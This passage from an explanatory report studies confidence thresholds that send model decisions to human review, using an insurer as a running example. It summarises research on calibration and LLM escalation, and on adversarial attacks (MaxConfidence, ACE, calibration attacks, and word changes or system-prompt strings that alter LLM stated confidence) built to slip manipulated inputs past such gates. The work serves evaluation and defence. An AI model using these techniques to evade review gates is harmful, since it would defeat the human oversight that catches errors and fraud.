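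The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, and two Qwen3.5 models had thresholds of 56% and 81%. The models had no information about the cost of an error or a review, so no particular threshold was correct. But a firm that swapped one of these models for another could multiply its reviewers' workload even if it kept the same prompt.

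The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate exceeded the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The individual estimates are rough because the method assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without a hint, and because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

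An average can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's average inferred accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but the inferred figure was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition with Wikipedia comments. No single temperature or offset could correct both errors.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to improve the models' decisions about when to escalate. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold, and counted how often each model made the better choice.

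| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Costs alone or reasoning alone barely helped the Qwen model. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also led it to escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out.

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, its success rate fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four. It still did the calculation correctly but used a made-up accuracy,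 usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. Fine-tuning had taught the model the cost rule, which a line of ordinary code can apply without training, but not how often its own answers are right.

### Stated confidence or token probabilities?

An operator can get a confidence number by asking the model for a percentage or by reading its token probabilities. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) compared the two methods in a sales assistant that runs on a single desktop computer. When a customer asks for a discount or changes an order, a language model chooses to commit to the quote, commit with conditions, or hold. It answers with one token, and the probabilities of the three option tokens serve as its confidence.

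These probabilities had an ECE of 0.016 without adjustment, and temperature scaling raised it slightly to 0.018. When the same model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the ECE was 0.125. The average error rate over all levels of coverage was also lower with token probabilities (0.092) than with stated confidence (0.152). Part of this difference in error rate is unrelated to confidence, because the model chose the right option less often when it also had to state a number (73.8% of the time, compared with 79.5%).

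The assistant's confidence threshold was the lowest that kept errors to 10% on a validation sample, with no correction for trying multiple thresholds. In a test of 1,512 simulated decisions, fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% to a manager, the assistant settled 38.0%, and the salesperson got the remaining 19.5%. The assistant was wrong on 10.6% of the decisions it settled, just over the target. The excess could be chance, but choosing a threshold this way also tends to push the error rate above the target.

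Applying the pricing rules alone to the same decisions would have been exactly as accurate as using the assistant. The assistant was less risky, with 15 of its commitments later falling below the minimum profit margin, compared with 26 under the rules, but its caution also led to unnecessary escalations to the manager. A second, slower model, meant to be consulted in doubtful cases, made only 1.5% of the commitment decisions and mostly just delayed the handover to the salesperson.

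Other comparisons of the two kinds of score have had different results, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason, which is that the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. They kept five open models' answers to four sets of questions fixed and computed the answers' token probabilities after different prompts. The average AUROC for token probabilities was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it did better than token probabilities in the first case and worse in the second. Which score did better clearly changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

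Token probabilities therefore look like the better choice for short answers from a fixed list, provided that the operator takes them from the same prompt that produced the answer. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. The easiest substitute is then to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and the results on ConfidenceBench suggest that this can be quite good or worse than useless, depending on the model.

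### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

All of these measurements cover only the kinds of input found in each test set. A gate in use will eventually receive other kinds, such as images from a new camera, a new form, or messages from customers who write in another language. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network usually becomes more confident as inputs move far from the training data.

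A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear formula in each. Now take an input and multiply it by a growing number $t$. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the raw score of answer $k$ is $t v_k + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. If answer 1 has the largest $v$, its confidence is

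$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} e^{-t(v_1 - v_k) - (a_1 - a_k)}},$$

which approaches 1 as $t$ grows. Suppose the constants are zero and the raw scores at $t = 1$ are 4, 1 and 0.5. Doubling the input doubles the scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, and the confidence rises from 0.926 to 0.997. At $t = 10$ it differs from 1 by about one part in ten trillion. The network has learned nothing about inputs out there. They are simply a long way from any boundary between answers.

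*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on images can't get arbitrarily close to 1 in this way. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they rescale their internal values. Any network with a softmax score can still be confident about an input that fits none of its answers, such as the insurer's photograph of a dog. Hein and his co-authors proposed training the network to give low confidence far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra answer whose score outgrows all the others as the input moves away from that data.

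Less extreme changes to the inputs also make a confidence threshold less reliable. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the corruption increased, accuracy at a given coverage (the share of predictions accepted without review) fell further below what it would have been if confidence had ranked every correct prediction above every incorrect one.

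Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models the same exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. The average AUROC of their token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep the error rate on accepted African-language answers no higher than the model's ordinary error rate in English, a gate could accept only 7.6% of those answers. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%. Recalibrating the scores separately for each language cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't change the share accepted, because it kept the answers in the same order.

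Unfamiliar language may be only part of the cause. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC was only 0.54, so confidence ranks answers badly wherever the models are often wrong. Grimbly could not fully separate the two explanations, but under either one, a gate sorts worst on the inputs with the most errors to catch.

Suppose a new phone camera processes pictures differently, and 1,000 of the insurer's daily claims now come from it. The model is right on only 80% of these claims but still scores them all above 0.95. The gate accepts them, and the 200 errors cost 40,000 euros a day, when reviewing all 1,000 claims would have cost 10,000. If some of these customers used to have their claims reviewed, the review queue gets shorter, and the insurer sees higher coverage and lower labour costs. It learns of the errors only when somebody checks the accepted claims or customers complain.

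## How many manipulated decisions slip through, and at what cost in false rejections?

A fraudster can deliberately look for the weakness that lets photos from the new phone camera past the insurer's gate by accident. To know how well the gate resists manipulation, the insurer has to measure how many manipulated claims get through, and how many honest customers wait for a reviewer because the gate is strict enough to stop the rest.

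### Two error rates that pull against each other

Let $s(x)$ be the confidence score for input $x$, $f(x)$ the model's answer, $y$ the right answer and $\tau$ the threshold. The false rejection rate $F$ is a probability over untampered inputs $x$, and the missed manipulation rate $M$ is a probability over manipulated inputs $\tilde x$:

$$F(\tau) = P\big(s(x) < \tau \ \text{and}\ f(x) = y\big), \qquad M(\tau) = P\big(s(\tilde x) \ge \tau \ \text{and}\ f(\tilde x) \neq y\big).$$

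If the manipulated inputs stay the same, raising the threshold can only increase $F$ and reduce $M$. On a graph with false rejections on the horizontal axis and missed manipulations on the vertical axis, an insurer with no gate is at the top left, where no honest claimant waits and the insurer pays every successful manipulation. With a threshold above 1, it is at the bottom right, where reviewers see every claim and no manipulation gets through. A good gate gives a curve that drops steeply at the left edge. Withholding claims at random would give a straight line between the two corners, so a curve above that line means the gate misses more manipulated claims than random selection would at the same rate of false rejections.

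$M$ counts only wrong answers, so it leaves out attacks that move the confidence and keep the answer.

The insurer can measure $F$ in advance on old claims, but $M$ depends on what the attackers do. Researchers therefore usually fix the false rejection rate before they attack the gate. The rate they allow varies widely. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), which trains a model to give manipulated images low confidence, sets the threshold so that the gate rejects at most 1% of the untampered images that the model classifies correctly. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) allows the gate to reject 10% of all untampered images. The insurer would have about 100 needless reviews a day at the first rate and about 1,000 at the second.

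### Twenty manipulated claims among ten thousand

If 20 of the day's 10,000 claims are manipulated and the gate withholds 10% of the honest ones, reviewers receive 998 honest claims. For simplicity, all 998 count as false rejections here, although in practice some would be honest mistakes that the review corrects.

If the gate also withholds 12 of the manipulated claims, those 12 make up 1.2% of the queue, so reviewers open about 84 claims for each manipulated one. The other eight manipulated claims get paid, which is a missed manipulation rate of 40%.

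Now suppose the attackers know of the gate and it withholds only two of their 20 claims. The other 18 get paid, so the missed manipulation rate is 90%. Manipulated claims make up 0.2% of the review queue, the same share as among all 10,000 claims. The insurer would have caught as many, on average, by picking 1,000 claims at random. Its dashboard would not show the change, because coverage would only have gone from 89.9% to 90.0%.

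The table extends the example to other thresholds, with invented figures.

| Threshold | Honest claims withheld | Manipulated claims stopped if attackers ignore the gate | Manipulated claims stopped if attackers know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 499 (5%) | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.95 | 998 (10%) | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.99 | 2,495 (25%) | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 0.999 | 4,990 (50%) | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

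Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1,497 reviews of honest claims, which cost 14,970 euros. Against attackers who ignore the gate, it stops four more manipulated claims and saves 800 euros. Each of those four claims would have to cost the insurer about 3,700 euros for the stricter threshold to break even.

The general rule resembles the one for honest errors. With $h$ honest and $m$ manipulated claims, a slightly higher threshold is worth having, as a defence against manipulation, when

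$$-\frac{dM}{dF} > \frac{h\,c_l}{m\,c_w}.$$

Here the right-hand side is (9,980 × 10) / (20 × 200), or about 25. Each extra percentage point of false rejections therefore has to lower the missed manipulation rate by at least about 25 points to be justified. Since that rate can't fall by more than 100 points, withholding more than about 4% of honest claims can't be justified if the only aim is to stop these 20 manipulated ones.

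The answer could change for two reasons. A fraudulent claim may cost far more than the 200 euros of an ordinary wrong decision, and $m$ will probably rise above 20, because people who get paid for doctored photographs have an incentive to send more.

### Why an attacker who ignores the gate often fails

How far past the decision boundary an attacker must push an input to satisfy the gate is easy to calculate when there are only two possible answers. Confidence then depends only on the lead $g$ of the higher raw score over the lower one:

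$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

Suppose that, for a photograph of an undamaged car, "refuse" leads "pay" by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.953. An attacker who wants only to flip the answer has to shift the lead by slightly more than 3. At that point "pay" has a confidence just above 0.5, and any sensible gate sends the claim to a reviewer. (With three possible answers, the confidence at the boundary can be as low as one third.)

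To pass a threshold of 0.95, "pay" must lead by $\ln 19$, or 2.94. This makes the attack harder, because the attacker now needs a total shift of 5.94, nearly twice what it takes to flip the decision alone. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases the required shift by only 28%, to 7.60, but in the table above it multiplies the honest claims in the queue by two and a half.

Sotgiu and colleagues warn that a defence is easy to overrate when it is tested with attacks that ignore its rejection rule. Such attacks may well produce images that the rule rejects, so the defence can look excellent in the test and fail as soon as somebody adjusts the attack.

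### One pixel and a cancer detector

Some attackers aim for high confidence but can't change the input enough to reach it. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on an IBM model that looks for mitosis, or cell division, in small images of breast tumour tissue. The model gives each image a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (mitosis). The attacker could submit images and see their scores, but could change only one of the 4,096 pixels in an image. The researchers used only clear cases, meaning mitosis images that scored above 0.9 and normal images that scored below 0.1.

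The paper describes attempts to hide mitosis in 5,343 images and to fake it in 80,725. Many searches stalled in the first round, especially on normal images, and the paper's percentages exclude them. Of the 3,749 remaining attempts to hide mitosis, 91% pushed the model's mitosis score below 0.5 and 24% pushed it below 0.05, where the model was more than 95% confident that the tissue was normal. Only 205 attempts to fake mitosis got past the first round. The paper reports that 84% of these raised the score above 0.5 and none reached 0.95.

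A missed manipulation rate should count the stalled attempts as failures:

| Attack | Images tried | Wrong answer at a threshold of 0.5 | Wrong answer at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide mitosis | 5,343 | 3,407 (64%) | 895 (17%) |
| Fake mitosis | 80,725 | 173 (0.2%) | 0 |

The figure of 173 is doubtful because the paper also gives a median final score of 0.31 for the same 205 images, which would mean that at least half of them stayed below 0.5. The highest score was 0.86, so a threshold of 0.95 would stop all of them either way.

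The higher threshold thus blocks about three quarters of the successful attempts to hide mitosis, but it can also send unaltered images to review. Before the attack, the median score of the 205 normal images was 0.048, just within the limit of 0.05, so up to half of them would have gone to a pathologist, even though the researchers had picked these images for being clear.

The gate also protects less well against the more harmful error. It stops every false alarm but lets through one in six attempts to conceal dividing cells. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the model detects large dark blobs, which one pixel can't imitate. An attacker who could change more pixels would not have that difficulty. But a person might notice the one-pixel change at once, because the pixel was usually bright yellow.

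### The attacker who aims for confidence

A fair test of a gate has to assume an attacker who wants to get past it. In 2018 Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot proposed such a test, which they called MaxConfidence. Among all the changes the attacker is allowed to make, it looks for the one that gives a wrong answer the highest possible confidence. In symbols, if $A(x)$ is the set of allowed alterations of $x$ and $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, the attacker computes

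$$p^* = \max_{\tilde x \in A(x)} \ \max_{k \neq y} \ p_k(\tilde x).$$

If any other alteration gets a wrong answer past the gate, the MaxConfidence alteration does too, because the other alteration's confidence is at least $\tau$ and $p^*$ is at least as high. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, since the same alteration is the best choice for all of them.

Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that this argument needs a threshold of at least one half. An answer with more than half the probability is always the model's top answer, but an answer with less may not be. Suppose the model gives "pay" 0.45 and "refuse" 0.55 for one altered photograph, and for another gives "pay" 0.40 and the other two answers 0.30 each. The first photograph has the higher probability for "pay", but the model still refuses the claim. With a threshold of 0.35, only the second would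 get the fraudster paid.

It also requires the attacker to find the true maximum. This is possible for a linear model, in which every raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs, because the logarithm of $p_k$ has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. With two answers and a fixed limit on the change to each input, the fast gradient sign method finds the maximum directly. When there are many inputs, tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift. If a photograph has 150,000 colour values and changing each by one step of brightness shifts the lead by 0.00004, the total shift is 6, enough to flip the claim in the earlier example and clear a threshold of 0.95.

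With a deep network, a tester can't be sure that the search has found the maximum, so the measured rate of missed manipulations is a lower bound on the true rate.

Goodfellow shows how a tester can tighten that bound. Suppose the insurer tries two ways of doctoring photographs on the same 20 claims, and each gets eight past the confidence threshold. If the tester reports the worse of the two results, the missed manipulation rate is 40%. But if the two methods succeed on different claims, an attacker who picks the better one for each claim gets 16 paid, and the rate is 80%. The tester therefore has to find the worst case for each claim before averaging. In Goodfellow's demonstration on handwritten digits, combining attacks was only slightly stronger than using the best single one.

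To pick the best of many attempts, an attacker needs a way to test them. Someone with a copy of the model can do this in private. The insurer's claimants have no copy, and a claimant who sends 50 versions of the same photo of a dented door may lose their account. Goodfellow notes that they could still choose the version that fools the most substitute models and hope that it also fools the insurer's model.

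### Deep Neural Rejection at 10% false rejections

Sotgiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own defence, Deep Neural Rejection, which replaces the softmax score with one that falls as an input moves away from the training examples of its class. It takes the network's internal values at three layers, fits a separate classifier to each, and combines the results. If the highest combined score doesn't exceed the threshold, the system rejects the image. The team compared this defence with an older version that uses only the last layer, and with a network that couldn't reject inputs.

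The attacker knew everything about the defence and altered each image, within the allowed limit, to raise the score of the strongest wrong answer as far as possible above that of the right one. The defence succeeded if it either rejected the attacked image or classified it correctly, so the missed manipulation rate is the share of attacked images that it accepted and misclassified.

On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, both gates did better than the undefended network. As the alterations grew from nothing to moderate, the gates rejected more images, because the altered images no longer resembled any class in the training data. With larger alterations, the gates stopped working, because the network's internal values for the attacked images were indistinguishable from those for ordinary examples of the wrong class.

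Reading three layers helped only slightly. A high rejection rate under attack is not enough to show that a gate works. Over part of the range, the older gate rejected more attacked images but missed more manipulations, because it made more mistakes on the images it accepted.

The journal version, *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, plots accuracy under attack against the false rejection rate and marks the operating point at a 10% false rejection rate. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more untampered images, as it does for the insurer.

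Sotgiu and colleagues argue that every gate must fail if the attacker can change the input enough, because the attacker could substitute a genuine example of another class. For instance, a claimant could send the insurer a photograph of somebody else's damaged car. The model would correctly detect damage, and its high confidence would be justified. A test is therefore useful for measuring how large a change the attacker needs and whether a person would notice it.

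Aiming for very high confidence may make an attack easier to detect. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that when an adversarial example made the classifier highly confident in a wrong answer, the internal activations were more abnormal, which made the example easier for a separate detector to catch. Attacks that tried to fool both the classifier and the detector ended up with low confidence, so a confidence check could reject many of them. The results on Deep Neural Rejection suggest that combining the two checks works less well once the attacker can make larger changes, because the internal activations then start to look normal as well.

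### Manipulated inputs that look certain

An attacker can get past the confidence threshold without knowing it exists. Many standard attacks keep increasing the model's error after the answer flips, until they reach the limit on how much they may change the input. When there are only two possible answers, this also maximises the model's confidence in the wrong one, because any probability the right answer loses goes to the wrong answer.

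Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran such an attack on 14 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range. They then checked whether the softmax score could separate untouched images from attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.37. If you picked one image of each kind at random, the attacked one would have the higher confidence 63% of the time. Used to find these attacks, the score does worse than a lottery, and the insurer's reviewers would see proportionally fewer manipulated claims in their queue than among the claims that skipped it. On untampered images, the same score was the better of the two that Kalita and Singh compared at finding the model's mistakes. (The other, which checks whether the answer survives small changes to the image, separated attacked from untouched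 images with an AUROC of 0.83.)

CLIP, a widely used model that classifies images by matching them to short written descriptions, shows a similar pattern. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 sets of images, from pets and aircraft to satellite pictures and tissue samples. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Average accuracy fell from 64.45% to 3.46%, 4.06% and 0.51% under three attacks.

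Lu and colleagues found that all three attacks made CLIP more confident on most of the 16 image sets, even though it got nearly everything wrong. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when most of the probability is on a few answers. They did not test a threshold, so their results don't give a missed manipulation rate. Still, a threshold tuned on untouched images would have little chance of catching these errors, because CLIP was usually more confident in them than in its answers on untouched images. Retraining the model reduced the effect.

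The evidence from audio is less clear-cut. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos, altering only the soundtrack. Their strongest attack changed 96.03% of the answers that VideoLLaMA2 had got right on one set of multiple-choice questions. Average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.850, compared with 0.930 on the original soundtracks. Hussain and colleagues conclude that such failures would be hard to detect by monitoring the model's confidence.

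That may be true, but two averages aren't enough to show it. If every attacked answer had a confidence of 0.85, a threshold of 0.90 would stop them all. If 85% of them had a confidence of 0.95 and the rest about 0.28, the average would be the same, but the threshold would let 85% through. The drop in confidence also varied with the attack. An attack that made the model pay more attention to the soundtrack changed 56% of the answers and lowered average confidence from 0.935 to 0.712. When the model had to describe a video in its own words, confidence hardly changed under any of the attacks, and in a few cases it rose by 0.01.

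The attack also required full access to the model, which the insurer's claimants lack, and perturbations built for one model mostly failed on others. In the strongest version of the attack, the added sound had about four times the energy of the original soundtrack, so a person listening would probably have noticed something wrong.

A small study of landmine recognition suggests the opposite. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a network on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They ran each image through the network 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and took the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. The network correctly classified one picture of a grenade with an uncertainty of 0.222. An iterated attack made the network call it a landmine and raised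 the uncertainty to 2.454, or to 5.614 when the attack was stronger. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, made the network call it a projectile with an uncertainty between 0.278 and 0.555.

A gate could easily have caught the iterated attack. But any threshold low enough to catch the single-step attack would also have rejected a noisy, untampered picture that the network classified correctly with an uncertainty of 0.839. The comparison uses only one attacked image, and neither attack was designed to keep the uncertainty low. Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say the method may not work against every attack.

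Their result may be consistent with the findings on CLIP, because the two studies measured different things. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and can't have a variance as high as 5.614, so the landmine figures appear to describe the raw scores. When an attack drives the raw scores up, they can vary more from run to run while one answer's score stays far above the others in every run. The variance would then be high, but the softmax score would be close to 1, so an ordinary confidence gate would accept the grenade as a landmine.

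## Can an attacker change the confidence and leave the answer alone?

The attackers in the last section all had to make the model give a wrong answer. When the model is already wrong, an attacker only needs to raise its confidence enough to avoid review. Suppose a fraudster sends the insurer a photograph of staged damage, and the model predicts "pay" with a confidence of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.95, the claim goes to a reviewer. To avoid this, the fraudster needs to raise the confidence above the threshold while keeping the prediction at "pay".

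An answer-preserving attack changes a model's confidence but not its answer. It usually takes less effort than changing the answer. With two possible answers, a confidence of 0.80 means the raw score for "pay" is 1.39 higher than the score for the other answer, so the fraudster has to raise that lead by about 1.6 to pass the threshold. The claimant in the last section, who also had to flip the decision, needed a shift of 5.94.

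### Cats, dogs and a decision boundary

In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv introduced an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing its answers, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). They explain it with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. A user wants only the classifier's most confident predictions. The classifier has mistaken one dog for a cat, but that picture lies close to the decision boundary, so it has the lowest confidence and the user never sees it. The attacker moves the correctly labelled pictures towards the boundary, without crossing it, and moves the mislabelled dog away from it. The predicted labels stay the same, but the dog now ranks above some correct predictions, so the user has to either accept the mistake or give up those correct predictions too.

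They did the same to a real network, EfficientNetB0. It had correctly labelled a picture of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a picture of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, its confidence was higher for the binoculars.

An ordinary adversarial attack fails unless it moves the input across the decision boundary. ACE only has to change how predictions rank by confidence, and a small change to each of two images can be enough to swap their ranks. It can also partly succeed, since ranking even one wrong answer above a right one does some damage. If an alteration would change the label, ACE tries a smaller one, and if none works it leaves the image unaltered, so the classifier's accuracy stays exactly the same.

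Suppose an attacker can alter all 10,000 of a day's photographs. On an ordinary day, the gate accepts 8,000 claims, 40 of them wrongly decided, and sends 2,000 to reviewers, 460 of them wrong. The attacker raises the confidence of those 460 wrong predictions and lowers the confidence of 460 correct ones. The model is still right 95% of the time and the gate still accepts 8,000 claims, but the accepted claims now include all 500 errors. These errors cost the insurer 100,000 euros instead of 8,000.

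Tracking the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. Tracking errors among the accepted claims would, but somebody would have to check those claims, which is the work the gate was supposed to save. Reviewers would also suddenly find nothing to correct, which is a warning sign that a manager could easily mistake for good news.

An attacker using ACE has to know which predictions are right to push the confidence of each one in the harmful direction. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that some attackers could use a second accurate model to find out, and that others might not care which predictions are right. Their example is someone who wants to bankrupt a lender and raises the confidence of every approval and lowers that of every refusal. The fraudster with the staged photograph doesn't need labels either, because he knows his claim is false.

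### The damage on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage as the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over every possible coverage. The table shows this area for two networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The limits are the most the attack could change any colour value, on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

| Attack | Limit, in brightness levels | EfficientNetB0 | ResNet50 |
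|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Black-box | 1.3 | 18.5% | 43.7% |
| Black-box | 12.8 | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| White-box | 0.13 | 29.2% | 26.9% |
| White-box | 1.3 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

EfficientNetB0 is wrong on 22.3% of these pictures, so a ranking at random would give an average selective risk of 22.3%. In the worst possible ranking, with every error on top, the selective risk is 1 until coverage $\phi$ reaches the overall error rate $e$, and $e/\phi$ after that. The average is

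$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{\phi}\,d\phi = e\,\Big(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\Big),$$

which comes to 55.8% for EfficientNetB0. The stronger white-box attack reached 55.3%, so it did almost as much damage as is mathematically possible. Somebody who asked the network for only the most confident fifth of its predictions would have received almost nothing but mistakes.

The black-box attack had less effect. With the smaller limit, EfficientNetB0's confidence was still somewhat better than a random ranking. ResNet50 did much worse, probably because the attacker's ten substitute networks were also ResNet50s.

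The figures for a limit of 0.13 brightness levels could only matter for an attacker who feeds numbers straight into the network. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the picture erases a change that small.

### Ensembles, dropout and a network trained to abstain

More elaborate confidence scores didn't stop the attack. Averaging ten ResNet50 networks helped against the smallest changes, where the average selective risk rose to 13.4%, compared with 26.9% for a single network. At the larger white-box limit, the risk for the averaged networks rose to 51.1%, nearly as high as for a single network.

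Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian network with less computation. A Bayesian network keeps a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set, and its answers should vary more across that range when its uncertainty about an input is higher. Galil and El-Yaniv measured uncertainty as the variance over ten runs of the network MobileNetV2. An attack aimed at this variance raised the average selective risk from 12.0% to 45.3%, and one aimed at the plain softmax score raised it to 62.4%, so an attacker may not need to know which of these scores the gate uses.

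SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output trained to accept or reject the network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of the pictures and was wrong on 0.67% of those. Under attack, it accepted the same share but was wrong on 8.29% of them. Those errors amounted to 6.45% of all the pictures, and the network's overall error rate was 6.46%, so it accepted nearly all of its mistakes.

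### Four ways to spoil calibration

ACE is about ranking, while *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) is about the confidence values themselves. It tested four attacks on image classifiers. Three aimed to make the classifier underconfident, overconfident or randomly confident. The fourth aimed to make it as miscalibrated as possible by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. In the main tests, the attacker could see the model's probabilities but not its parameters, and, as with ACE, the answers had to stay the same.

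The worst expected calibration error (ECE) that such an attack can cause is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $K$ the number of possible answers. The lowest confidence that a top answer can have is $1/K$, so each right answer contributes a gap of at most $1 - 1/K$ and each wrong one a gap of at most 1:

$$a\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1-a) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}.$$

For a ResNet-50 network that was right on 88.1% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, the limit on the ECE is 0.991. The attack raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing the network's accuracy, typically with about 42 queries per picture. More queries would have brought the ECE closer to the limit.

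ECE is a poor measure of the danger to a gate, though. The overconfidence attack raised it only to 0.124, which Obadinma and colleagues consider a modest effect because high confidence is appropriate for a model that is usually right. But the average confidence rose to 0.996, which requires at least 92% of the predictions to score above 0.95. A gate with that threshold would therefore have accepted nearly everything from a model that is wrong 12% of the time.

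Confidence is easier to lower than to raise. The researchers took CIFAR-100 pictures on which the model was about 90% confident and tried to move the score by ten points. With ResNet-50, lowering it took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. With a vision transformer, the kind of network language models use, lowering it took 20 and raising it took 884. Softmax, which converts a model's raw scores into confidence, explains at least part of the difference. With two possible answers, going from 0.90 to 0.80 means reducing the top answer's lead in raw score by 0.8, but going from 0.90 to 0.99 means increasing it by 2.4. The difference in difficulty favours an attacker who wants to force human review over one who wants to avoid it.

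Software that detects adversarial images had more trouble with these attacks than with ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100. Against an ordinary black-box attack, the detectors' AUROCs for telling attacked images from clean ones were 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00. Against the worst-case calibration attack, they were 0.55, 0.89 and 0.72. But on German traffic signs, one detector detected the white-box version of the calibration attack almost perfectly.

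Recalibrating with temperature scaling didn't help. ResNet-50's ECE after the attack was 0.643, slightly worse than without the scaling, because one temperature for all inputs can't undo an attack that pushes some scores up and others down. Obadinma and colleagues' own method, compression scaling, moves low scores up into a narrow band near the top and cut the ECE to 0.218. This lowers the ECE because most answers are right and so deserve a high score. A gate would gain little from it, because the wrong answers that the attack has pushed to the top stay there.

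### When a language model states its own confidence

If a language model only states its confidence as a percentage, an attacker has no probabilities to work on but can still change the wording of the question. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the stated percentage with changes meant to keep the question's meaning, such as synonyms, swapped or missing words, and typos. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with three sets of questions and four ways of asking for the confidence.

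Changing words at random and keeping the changes that worked lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of the questions by an average of 17.6 points, which reduced the average over all questions by 7.6 points. Obadinma and Zhu also searched for strings of words that lower the confidence on any question when added to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Their strongest attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%. Most of the defences they tried did nothing or made matters worse.

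These attacks often change the answer as well as the confidence. The word changes altered 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step through questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its average stated confidence fell only from 96.6% to 94.8%, but its answer changed on 24% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. For an operator with a threshold of 90%, these changed answers may be more worrying than the fall in confidence, because many of them could still pass without human review.

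Every attack in the study aimed to lower the confidence, so the results are little guide to the fraudster with the staged photograph, who would want to raise it. Stated percentages are often above 90% before any attack, so there may be little room to raise them, and a gate that relies on them may already accept most of the errors.

### The same answer, byte for byte

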